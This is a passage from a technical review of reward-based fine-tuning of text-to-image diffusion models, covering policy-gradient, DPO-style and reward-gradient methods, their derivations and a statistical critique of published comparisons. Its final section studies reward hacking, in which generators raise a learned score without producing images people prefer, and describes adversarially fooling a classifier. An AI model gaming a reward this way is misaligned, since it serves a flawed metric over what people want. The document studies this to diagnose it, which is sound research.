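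The right-hand side is simple because both models use Gaussians with the same variance, so only their means can differ. It is stricter than the penalty in the ideal objective because it also penalizes a model that produces the same images through different intermediate latents.

Fan and colleagues used DPOK to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the ImageReward score, usually with one prompt per model. For "A green colored rabbit", training without the KL penalty could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes, while training with it kept both the reward and a separate aesthetic score high. They also compared DPOK with reward-weighted training, using 20,000 images and a KL penalty for each. Eight raters preferred DPOK's images for both prompt match and quality. The comparison covers only four prompts, and DPOK differed from reward-weighted training both in its loss and in its use of freshly generated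 images.

Training on many prompts worked too, though it took longer and needed more tuning. On 183 prompts from the DrawBench test set, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58 with almost no change in the aesthetic score.

It was less clear whether the penalty is necessary. Black and colleagues trained a single model without the penalty on Fan and colleagues' four test prompts and got higher scores than DPOK's published ones. But the aesthetic score for one prompt began to fall within 25,000 images, so they had to choose when to stop training.

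### Making a deterministic sampler random

Flow-matching models posed a new problem for policy gradients. Their usual sampler adds no noise after the start, so each latent fully determines the next. That leaves policy gradients no useful step probability to raise, and images for a prompt differ only in their starting noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the sampler during training. From the latent $z_t$ and the predicted velocity $v_\theta$, the network's estimate of the noise in the latent is $\hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v_\theta$. A step of size $h$ then becomes

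$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\left(v_\theta + \frac{g_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + g_t\sqrt{h}\;\xi, \qquad g_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}.$$

This step removes more predicted noise than the ordinary step and adds fresh noise $\xi$ in its place. A latent at level $t$ contains noise with variance $t^2$. The extra removal lowers that variance by about $g_t^2h$, and the fresh noise adds $g_t^2h$ back. In the limit of small steps, the latents keep the same distribution at every noise level, but each step is now drawn from a Gaussian with a known probability density.

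The constant $a$ sets how much the images vary. Learning was slow at 0.1, and 0.7 worked best. Much larger values spoiled the images so badly that every reward was zero. Liu and colleagues also found that training on rougher images, generated in 10 steps instead of 40, was more than four times faster and didn't lower the final reward. The finished model still used 40 steps.

The rest of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from language models. The current model generates a group of images for each prompt, 24 in the released models. Each image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, and 6 of the 24 are correct, each correct image has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 4.8, so a rare success is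 weighted heavily. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. The update uses DDPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty for each step, which for flow matching is proportional to $\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for GenEval and for rendering text. An object detector supplied the GenEval reward. For text, the reward was one minus the share of characters that would have to change to match the requested words.

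| Test | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval-style prompts, object types not in training | 64% | 90% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| Text rendering | 59% | 92% |

The same detector produced both the GenEval rewards and the test scores, although the test prompts were new. A different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, supports the gain in positioning: the model's score for arranging objects rose from 0.29 to 0.54, while its texture score fell from 0.73 to 0.72. Without the KL penalty, Flow-GRPO reached similar task scores but lost image quality or variety.

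### What the gain on GenEval consists of

A higher score could mean that the model succeeds more often at things it could already draw, or that it can now draw new things. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) distinguished these possibilities by generating 32 images per prompt from the released model and its base. None of the 553 prompts appeared in training.

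For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one image from the tuned model was about as likely to match the prompt as the best of 4 to 10 images from the base model. Given 32 attempts, the base model solved almost every such prompt. Across these four skills and a fifth, assigning colours to particular objects, letting the detector choose among eight base images recovered 90% of the gain from tuning. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that choosing the best of the original model's images came close to the result of training with reward weighting.

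On position prompts, by contrast, the base model arranged objects correctly in 16% of its images and the tuned model in 94%. The base model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of these prompts, and the tuned model got those 31 right 93% of the time. Even with 128 attempts per prompt, the base model solved only 89% of the position prompts.

The model cannot learn an arrangement from a group that contains no correct example of it, so Zhang and Liu propose that the signal comes from other prompts. The base model tends to neglect words such as "left of" wherever they appear, and all prompts use the same weights, so successes on some prompts can correct this fault on the others. Black and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the dolphin.

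Zhang and Liu's own smaller training run fits this account but shows that the correction only partly carries over to new objects. After 78,000 training images, all for position prompts, the model was tested on prompts that the base model had never solved. It succeeded 45% of the time when both objects had appeared in training and 14% when neither had. The run used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not replicate.

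### DanceGRPO and the variants that followed

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, in the same month and applied it to older diffusion models, flow-matching models and video. Their main concern was scale. They write that DDPO and DPOK become unstable beyond small sets of prompts, such as sets of fewer than 100. That figure is too low, since Black and colleagues used 398 prompts for one task, but DanceGRPO still trained on many more, over 10,000.

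All images in a DanceGRPO group start from the same noise, so they differ only through the noise added during sampling. Xue and colleagues introduced this after different starting noise led to instability and reward hacking in video training. They leave out the KL penalty because it made little difference in their tests, unlike in those of Liu and colleagues. With several scorers, they compute an advantage for each and add these up, so a scorer with a wide numerical range does not dominate. On FLUX, training on an HPS score alone lowered the GenEval result from 0.66 to 0.56, and adding a CLIP score for prompt match raised it to 0.69.

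Xue and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the HPS-v2.1 score with four methods. The base model averaged 0.239. DanceGRPO reached 0.365, ReFL 0.357, DDPO 0.297 and an online preference loss 0.241. The narrow lead over ReFL means little, because the methods were evaluated on the same score they trained on and the team ran the competing methods itself. The large lead over DDPO is better evidence that DanceGRPO's newer policy-gradient recipe made a difference.

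*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in follow-up work since then. The most useful variants address a few clear weaknesses. Flow-GRPO gives every step in generating an image the same advantage, whether or not that step caused the result, so TempFlow-GRPO varies the credit across steps. MixGRPO saves computation by training only a window of steps that moves along the chain. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and learns from the distances between related samples. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the model, because generating new ones takes a lot of computation, and uses probability ratios to correct for the difference between the earlier and current versions.

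DiffusionNFT makes a more basic change. According to Zhang and Liu, it drops step probabilities and instead adds noise to good and bad images, as ordinary diffusion training does, and contrasts them. Policy-gradient training then no longer needs a random sampler, and its loss looks much more like that of an indirect method.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, brings direct preference optimization (DPO) to diffusion models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, set out the derivation, which starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

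$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

The term $\beta\log Z(c)$ is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing the ideal model $p^*$ with the model in training leaves a loss that contains no reward:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right].$$

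Training thus raises the probability of the preferred image $x_w$ relative to the base model by more than that of the rejected image $x_l$. A diffusion model can't compute these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO compares whole denoising chains. The chains that would have led to a given image are also out of reach, and the method substitutes latents made by adding noise to the finished image. Each comparison then reduces to denoising errors. Write the change in error since the base model as

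$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$ added. The final loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\,\big[\Delta(x_w)-\Delta(x_l)\big]\Big)\right],$$

with $T$ the number of steps and $\omega_t$ a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the preferred image than at denoising the rejected one, each measured against the base model.

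The loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both images. If $\beta T\omega_t = 1$ and training raises the error by 0.2 on the preferred image and by 1.2 on the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The rejected image in effect has a negative weight, which brings the danger of negative weights. The sigmoid limits this danger because a pair's influence fades as the gap between the two errors grows.

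Learning from differences also helps when the training images are mediocre. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse, probably because SDXL already generated better images than those in the dataset. A model trained with a preference loss can still learn from such pairs, since the preferred image only has to be better than the other one.

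Scores in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) support this. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, SDXL's average ImageReward score was 0.51 before tuning, 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 after Diffusion-DPO. The small gain from ordinary fine-tuning conflicts with *Diffusion-RPO*'s result, but Diffusion-DPO also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on two other prompt sets.

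*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* also proposes a newer loss. Human raters preferred its images to Diffusion-DPO's on all three questions asked. Li and colleagues instead improve the substituted latents by running the deterministic sampler backwards from each image to estimate the chain that would have produced it. They report that training converges more than twice as fast.

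### D3PO: new pairs and exact step probabilities

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, often made by other generators. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, let the current model generate the images and asked people to judge them. Their method, D3PO, keeps the latents from each run, so it can use the exact Gaussian probabilities, as DDPO does. It applies the DPO loss to one step at a time:

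$$L_t = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^w_{t-1}\mid z^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^w_{t-1}\mid z^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^l_{t-1}\mid z^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^l_{t-1}\mid z^l_t,c)}\right)\right].$$

Yang and colleagues estimate that applying the loss to a whole chain at once would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the loss by step avoids this but requires the crude assumption that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one. Flow-GRPO makes much the same assumption.

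The method suits faults that people recognise easily but that have no good scorer. For the prompt "1 hand", people marked the deformed hands among 1,000 new images in each of five rounds, and the share of normal hands rose. A similar procedure made the output of suggestive prompts safer. In these experiments, the model from each round became the reference for the next, so the penalty limited the change in each round but not the total change from the original model.

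To improve how well images match their prompts, Yang and colleagues collected judgements on 4,000 new pairs in each of ten rounds, then compared four versions of the model on 300 prompts, with five raters per image. Raters preferred D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, images from reward-weighted training 18.7%, the original model's images 14.7%, and images from ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images 11%. This is a strong result for D3PO, although it required 40,000 human judgements on images that are useful mainly for the model that made them.

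### Three questions in place of one label

The answers to three separate questions describe all these methods better than the labels "direct" and "indirect". In the table, a fixed rule, such as a check with an object detector, counts as a reward model.

| Examples | Does training use the reward's gradient? | Does the current model make the images? | Is there a reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Yes | Yes | Yes |
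| SRPO on real photographs | Yes | No | Yes |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO, RAFT | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Weird image" labels, HIVE, Lee and colleagues' weighting | No | No | Yes |
| D3PO | No | Yes | No |
| Diffusion-DPO, Emu's hand-picked images | No | No | No |

A reward gradient requires a reward model, which rules out two of the eight combinations. Existing methods fill the other six. "Direct" describes the first two rows and "indirect" covers some of the methods in the other four, so the labels concern only the first question. They don't specify where the images come from or whether anyone trained a reward model. The three questions also don't distinguish RAFT from DDPO, which share a row but use different losses.

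The methods that Xu and colleagues originally contrasted differ on both of the first two questions. ReFL and policy-gradient methods differ only on the first, and when Xue and colleagues compared ReFL with DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method, the two performed almost equally well.

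## Does direct tuning give better images?

The claim that direct tuning works better than indirect tuning began with one experiment in the ImageReward paper. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL and with three indirect methods: filtering and relabelling, reward weighting, and three rounds of RAFT. People then ranked the models' images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 difficult prompts from a benchmark.

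Two strengths of the design are that every method used the same scorer, ImageReward, for tuning and that people judged the results. The table shows how often people preferred each tuned model to the base model, and how often they preferred ReFL to each of the others.

| Method | Win rate against the base model, user prompts | Win rate against the base model, benchmark prompts | ReFL's win rate against it, user prompts |
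|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% | – |
| Filtering and relabelling | 55.2% | 51.7% | 52% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% | 60% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.9% | 33.0% | 76% |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0% | 26.2% | 85% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% | 67% |

ReFL came first on both sets of prompts, but it beat filtering by only 52% to 48%. On the user prompts, the published win counts for the seven models add up to 7,784. Seven models form 21 pairs and every untied comparison produces one win, so each pair had about 371 untied comparisons on average. ReFL therefore beat filtering by roughly 193 to 178. If people had no preference, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 44% of the time. Distinguishing a true preference of 52% from an even split would take about 2,400 comparisons.

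Other results in the table are less likely to be due to chance. With 371 comparisons, the standard error is 2.6 points, so ReFL's 58.8% against the base model is more than three standard errors above an even split, and filtering's 55.2% is two standard errors above. ReFL's wins over reward weighting and RAFT are also far too large to be due to chance.

ReFL's lead over filtering is larger on the benchmark prompts, where its win rate against the base model is 58.5% and filtering's is 51.7%. Each rate comes from only about 200 untied comparisons, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors. There were only 90 prompts, so people must have judged some more than once, and repeated judgements of one prompt carry less information than judgements of different prompts. The experiment supports the claim that ReFL improves the base model and beats reward weighting and RAFT as Xu and colleagues ran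 them, but it does not establish that ReFL beats filtering.

### How Xu and colleagues ran the indirect methods

The versions of reward weighting and RAFT that lost so clearly were different from the originals in important ways. Lee and colleagues' reward model had learned to output 0 for bad images, so those images contributed almost nothing to the loss. ImageReward's scores instead follow a rough bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Xu and colleagues rescaled them to between 0 and 1, with the lowest score in the sample becoming 0 and the highest 1.

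If the scores run from −3 to 3, an image one standard deviation above the average has a weight of 0.67, and one a standard deviation below it has a weight of 0.33. The lower-scoring image still counts half as much as the higher-scoring one. With exponential weights at $\beta = 1$, it would count about 14% as much.

Xu and colleagues blame the 0-to-1 range, because it lets poor images keep some influence. That is a fair description of their version, but exponential weights or a filter would have removed most of this influence. Removing it may not have helped much, though, since Black and colleagues found that their mild exponential weights and their top-tenth filter raised rewards about equally well.

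Weak weighting also cannot explain why the reward-weighted model did worse than the base model. With equal weights, training a model on its own images should mostly teach it to keep making similar ones, and favouring the better images should help a little. Something else in the run probably damaged the pictures. Lee and colleagues had seen such damage when they trained only on labelled generated images, which nearly doubled the Fréchet Inception Distance. The comparison lacks a control model trained on the same images with equal weights, which would have separated this damage from the effect of the rewards.

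For RAFT, Xu and colleagues generated 100,000 images per round and trained on the 10,000 that ImageReward selected. They attribute the decline over three rounds to overfitting and to the limits of the generator, which may produce no good image for a hard prompt. The generator's limits could explain why RAFT stopped improving, but not why it fell to 21%, since the best of several poor images is no worse than a typical one. Xu and colleagues note that RAFT's inventors proposed an "expert generator" to guard against overfitting, but don't describe using one in their replication. They argue that an expert generator would also fail on some user prompts.

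Classifier-free guidance is another possible explanation for the decline in RAFT's win rates. Black and colleagues saw the same pattern when they filtered repeatedly, with results getting worse after the first round until they trained the guided prediction. The description of the RAFT replication doesn't mention that step. If guidance caused the decline, the fault is in the training procedure and can be fixed, so the result is weak evidence about filtering in general.

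The replication of filtering stayed closer to the original, but Xu and colleagues used much smaller datasets than Wu and colleagues: 10,000 preferred images, 10,000 non-preferred images with the prefix "Weird image.", and 20,000 real images. They also don't mention using "Weird image." as a negative prompt during sampling, which is how the original method makes use of the non-preferred images. If they left this step out, filtering nearly matched ReFL with half of the filtering method missing.

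All methods used the same learning rate and trained for one pass through the data. At ReFL's batch size, a pass through 20,000 real and 20,000 generated images takes about 310 updates. Lee and colleagues used 10,000 updates, as did Wu and colleagues. The comparison may be unfair because a learning rate and training length that suit one loss may not suit another. ReFL's own training was just as short, so the experiment may understate what both approaches can do.

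Xu and colleagues give two more reasons for ReFL's advantage. The first is that the original tests of RAFT and reward weighting used narrow prompts, whereas real users write varied and complex ones. This may explain why the methods did well in their inventors' tests, but it can't explain the result of the reward weighting replication, whose 2,000 training prompts came from the same collection of user prompts as the test set. They also argue that a gradient guides the model more directly than a "Weird image." label. This is a plausible reason to expect a difference, but the difference in the 52-to-48 result is small.

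### Training against simply choosing the best image

A comparison in an appendix to the same paper is less favourable to ReFL. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues took 64 images and kept the one a scorer ranked highest. They also trained a model with ReFL on the same scorer and used a single image from it. They repeated this with three scorers, and people ranked the results alongside images from the base model.

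| Scorer | Best of 64, user prompts | ReFL, user prompts | Best of 64, benchmark prompts | ReFL, benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2% | 52.9% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 56.9% | 72.7% | 55.1% |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 58.4% | 74.4% | 58.7% |

All the figures are win rates against the base model. Selection leads ReFL by 14 to 18 points in every row, on both sets of prompts. The win counts imply about 175 untied comparisons per pair on the user prompts, so no single row is precise, but the lead is consistent. With HPS as the scorer, ReFL's 52.9% could be due to chance, while selection with the same scorer still gave images that people clearly preferred.

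The average ImageReward score on the user prompts was 0.11 for the base model, 0.61 for ReFL and 1.34 for the best of 64 images from the base model. ReFL's gain was about 41% of the gain from selecting the best image. If the scores of a prompt's images follow a bell curve, choosing the best of three or four images would match ReFL's average. Lee and colleagues had found something similar for reward weighting, which barely beat picking the best 4 of 16 images from the untuned model.

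Selection is slow for users because it means generating 64 images to keep one, which is why Xu and colleagues developed ReFL. But it is a useful benchmark for training, because it shows that the base model could already produce images that people chose almost three times out of four, and that ImageReward could identify them. Neither ReFL nor filtering trained the model to produce images that good on the first try.

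### Rewards without human judges

With longer training, direct methods can score higher than selecting the best of several images from the base model, at least on the reward used for training. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 10,000 steps with HPSv2 as the reward. Their best version, DRaFT-LV, had a higher average HPSv2 score than both ReFL and the best of 16 images from the base model.

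No human raters took part in this comparison, and the size of the gain is a reason for caution. DRaFT-LV raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score from 0.270 to 0.354. The best of the other generators in the same table, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, scored 0.279, and the much larger SDXL Base 0.9 scored 0.277. If these scores are taken at face value, fine-tuning produced about nine times the improvement that switching to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 would have.

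Clark and colleagues also changed the training prompts and the training scorer separately. DRaFT-LV kept 78% of its gain on the HPSv2 test when trained with HPSv2 as the reward but prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and only 21% when trained with PickScore as the reward. The improvement therefore carries over to new prompts far better than to a new scorer. Some loss is natural because the two scorers measure somewhat different things, but a gain that appears mainly on the scorer used for training is weak evidence that people would like the images more.

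The same limitation applies to DDPO's better results than reward-weighted regression, which Black and colleagues measured only by the reward. This is less of a problem for file size, because the reward is what the experiment was meant to change. The aesthetic results need more care, because Clark and colleagues report that the original version had a bug in the reward, and that DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images when Black reran it.

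Xu and colleagues' finding that ReFL beats reward weighting doesn't prove that the reward's gradient made the difference, because DDPO also beats reward weighting without using the gradient. In the D3PO study, human raters chose images from D3PO about three times as often as images from reward-weighted training, and D3PO has no reward model to take a gradient from. Reward weighting seems to be a weak method in general, so it doesn't represent indirect training well.

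### When people disagree with the trained score

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to rank two methods by the score used in training. It compares ordinary ReFL with a variant that relies more on real images. In three out of four updates, the variant adds noise to a real image, has the model remove it, and combines the reward's gradient with the ordinary denoising loss. The fourth update is standard ReFL. During sampling, the untuned model runs the first 30 or 35 of 40 steps and the tuned model runs the rest.

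Twenty people cast 4,800 votes on diversity, match to the prompt and visual appeal. The table compares their votes on prompt match and visual appeal with the score each model trained on.

| Base model and trained scorer | Trained score, ReFL | Trained score, ImageReFL | Votes for ImageReFL on appeal | Votes for ImageReFL on prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 37.80 | 37.00 | 45.9% | 51.8% |
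| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 23.55 | 23.54 | 73.3% | 56.5% |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 39.31 | 37.00 | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| SDXL, PickScore | 24.71 | 24.60 | 68.8% | 60.8% |

ReFL had the higher trained score in every row, though the difference in the second was negligible. People found ImageReFL's images more appealing in three of the four rows. The trained score and the votes disagreed most for SDXL with HPSv2.1, where ReFL scored more than two points higher but ImageReFL won 72% of the votes on appeal.

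ImageReward, which was not used in training, matched people's preferences better. It gave ImageReFL higher scores in all four cases, and the margin was smallest on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, the only case where people leaned slightly towards ReFL. Scores from reward models not used in training can therefore provide some evidence about quality, although four cases are too few to say how reliable they are.

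Both methods use the reward's gradient, so the study doesn't compare direct with indirect training. It suggests that adding real images and the usual loss can improve a direct method, even as the score used for training falls. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of leaving the early steps to the untuned model.

Ordinary direct tuning can lower human ratings on newer generators. In Shen and colleagues' tests on FLUX.1-dev, annotators rated a smaller share of images excellent after ReFL or DRaFT-LV than before tuning, while SRPO raised that share more than fivefold. All three methods are direct, yet their results differ much more than those of ReFL and filtering did in the original experiment.

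### Tests on current models

Recent tests rarely compare a direct method with a filtered one. In the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues compared their policy-gradient method with supervised fine-tuning, reward-weighted regression and a preference loss on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and with versions of these methods that generate new images during training. Flow-GRPO scored much higher than all of them on automatic measures. This is good evidence that ordinary supervised losses, at least as Liu and colleagues implemented them, raise a reward less effectively than a policy gradient. None of the methods they list passes the reward's gradient into the generator, so the result is not evidence for direct tuning in Xu and colleagues' sense.

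*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests the effect of the gradient more specifically. Finite differences estimate a function's slope from its values at nearby points, so this approach needs only the rewards. An ablation replaced the estimate with the true reward gradient. The finite-difference version scored 82.1 and 83.1 on two measures, compared with 81.5 and 83.7 for the true gradient and 71.1 and 79.6 for Flow-GRPO. Using the exact gradient made almost no difference to the final scores, while changing the rest of the training method made a large one. No human rating study accompanies these numbers, but the comparison holds more of the method constant than the one between ReFL and filtering did.

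The newest work on reward gradients mostly compares direct methods with each other. Wang and colleagues tested FlowBP against ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRTune and LeapAlign on three flow-matching models, including the nine-billion-parameter FLUX.2-Klein. They trained on HPSv2.1 and kept it separate from four other automatic measures, including PickScore and ImageReward. This separation guards against some of the problems Sorokin and colleagues found, but the test included no filtered or supervised baseline.

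*Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues, 2026) improves on the 2023 experiment in another way. Its method, SERF, computes the reward's gradient on a finished image, adds new noise to that image, and trains the network to match the base model's velocity, shifted according to the gradient. The loss is an ordinary squared error, as in indirect training, but its target contains the reward's gradient.

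One experiment compared SERF with four other gradient-based methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained for 300 updates. Varying the learning rate for DRaFT-LV and the strength of the reward for the others produced models at several reward levels, so the methods could be compared by how much image quality and variety each kept for a given gain in reward. SERF offered a better trade-off than the others on automatic measures.

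Passaro, Ruscio and their colleagues did not include a filtered model in this test, though they could have done so by varying the number of images per prompt or the selection threshold. Xu and colleagues' comparison on a 2022 model is still the main evidence on whether people prefer images from tuning with a reward gradient or from filtering with the same scorer, with an estimated 193 votes to 178.

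## Which methods exploit the reward model and lose variety?

A reward model learns from a limited sample of human choices, so some of its scores are wrong, and a generator trained to maximise the score will find some of these errors. The main objection to direct tuning is that it finds them fastest, because the reward's gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, whether or not a person would see an improvement. Attackers use the same kind of gradient to make adversarial examples, images altered just enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

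Clark and colleagues used their own method, DRaFT, to fool an image classifier. They replaced the preference score with a standard classifier's confidence in a wrong answer, which trained the generator to draw a mouse that the classifier would label as a cat. A preference scorer is also a neural network and could be fooled in the same way, because the algorithm does not distinguish between a score that rises because the picture is better and one that rises because the scorer is fooled.

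### Two failures that often come together

Reward hacking means raising the score without making images that people prefer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a reward is hackable if a model that maximises it can do worse than the base model on what people want. Loss of variety means a model's images for a prompt become more alike.

A perfect reward model would end hacking, but the generator could still lose variety, because drawing the single best image every time gives the highest average reward. The KL penalty works against this, as writing it out shows:

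$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(p_\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)].$$

The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more images. It is the only term in the usual objective that directly favors variety, and methods without a KL penalty omit it. A model can also exploit the reward model without losing variety, for example by generating a thousand different scenes that are all oversaturated.

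Reward hacking and loss of variety need separate measurements. Human votes, or scorers that played no part in training, can reveal hacking. For variety, most studies generate several images per prompt and average the distance between their representations in an image network such as DINO. However, scorers trained on data similar to the reward model's can share its bias, and, as Zhang and Liu point out, the variety measure counts errors as variety. A model that gets the number of dogs wrong in five different ways scores as more varied than one that always gets it right.

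### What direct tuning does to the pictures

When Clark and colleagues trained on an aesthetic score with 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first and then collapsed into near-identical high-scoring pictures. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less like photographs, and training too far on either HPSv2 or PickScore reduced variety. Models tuned on preferences added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward was a plain CLIP score, the score kept improving while the pictures got worse.

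Sorokin and colleagues saw the same pattern with ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.5. As the HPSv2.1 score rose, faces began to look alike across prompts and spots of light kept appearing in the backgrounds. People also compared rows of images from ReFL with rows from ImageReFL, a variant that relies more on real images. ImageReFL won between 68.5% and 77.3% of the votes on variety in all four set-ups.

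### Does it help to avoid the gradient?

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, argue that policy gradients are less exposed. A direct method follows the scorer's input gradient exactly for every image. A policy gradient never computes it and follows it only on average, smoothed by the noise that the sampler adds. For an image with mean $\mu$ and added noise $\eta\xi$, the smoothing looks like this:

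$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\xi[r(\mu+\eta\xi)] = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\nabla r(\mu+\eta\xi)] = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi[r(\mu+\eta\xi)\,\xi].$$

The reward $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, for example, has a steady slope of 1 plus a tiny ripple. The ripple adds at most 0.01 to the reward, but its slope swings between −10 and 10, so an exact gradient mostly follows the ripple and small steps get stuck at its nearest peak. Averaging over noise with a spread of 0.005 multiplies the ripple's slope by about 0.000004 and leaves the steady slope unchanged.

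The middle expression in the equation is an average of exact gradients, and it equals the policy gradient on the right. The protection therefore comes from the noise, and a direct method that trained through the same noisy sampler would follow the same smoothed slope on average. Smoothing also removes only narrow errors. If a scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours everywhere, smoothing doesn't remove that preference, and both kinds of training follow it.

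*ReDiF* compares both methods with the same reward, starting weights and amount of data. The task is step distillation, which trains a fast "student" generator to reproduce in a few steps what its "teacher" generates in many. The reward is the similarity between the student's and teacher's images, as measured by one or four image networks, so no human preferences are involved. A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) means the student's images are closer to real ones, and recall measures how much of the real images' variety the student covers.

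| Task and reward | FID, policy gradient | FID, direct | Recall, policy gradient | Recall, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| ImageNet, four networks | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 0.622 | 0.578 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, one network | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, four networks | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 0.190 | 0.191 |

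The policy gradient has the lower FID in every row. The gap is clear on Stable Diffusion, but on ImageNet it is about as large as the variation between runs. Recall is also higher for the policy gradient, except in the last row, where the two are level. The direct version used a deterministic sampler and a shortened gradient, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Both methods were also trained for the same length, which may have suited one better than the other.

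Tighkhorshid and colleagues say their method is "not immune" to reward hacking, which they call its central limitation. They stopped the Stable Diffusion run after 20 short rounds of 16 images each. When they let it continue, image quality held for a few more rounds and then fell, with regular artefacts by round 35 that the reward did not penalise. Because the decline did not show in the reward, they had used FID on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

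### Reward hacking without a gradient

The clearest cases of reward hacking under policy gradients involve rewards that have no usable gradient. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Over 600 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while the HPSv3 preference score fell from 9.70 to 8.11 and their measure of variety fell from 21.8 to 18.2. The images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred.

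Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that hacking is usually worse with such rule-based rewards than with preference scores. Their method is also a policy gradient, but it learns to predict the final reward from each partly denoised latent. Training on a preference score led to recurring styles and colours, while training on GenEval led to bare or missing backgrounds. GenEval's detector checks only the requested objects, so leaving out the background doesn't lower the reward. Hacking may therefore depend more on what the reward fails to measure than on whether training uses the reward's gradient.

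Policy gradients also reduce variety. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) reports that DDPO raised a face generator's average aesthetic score from 5.11 to 5.58, and that the new faces clustered around the original model's highest-scoring face.

Zhang and Liu measured the loss of variety in Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model, which includes a KL penalty. The average distance between images for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, and it fell for every skill. Part of the drop is due to fewer failures. The largest fall, from 0.39 to 0.22, was on prompts about the position of objects, where the model had learned one stock layout.

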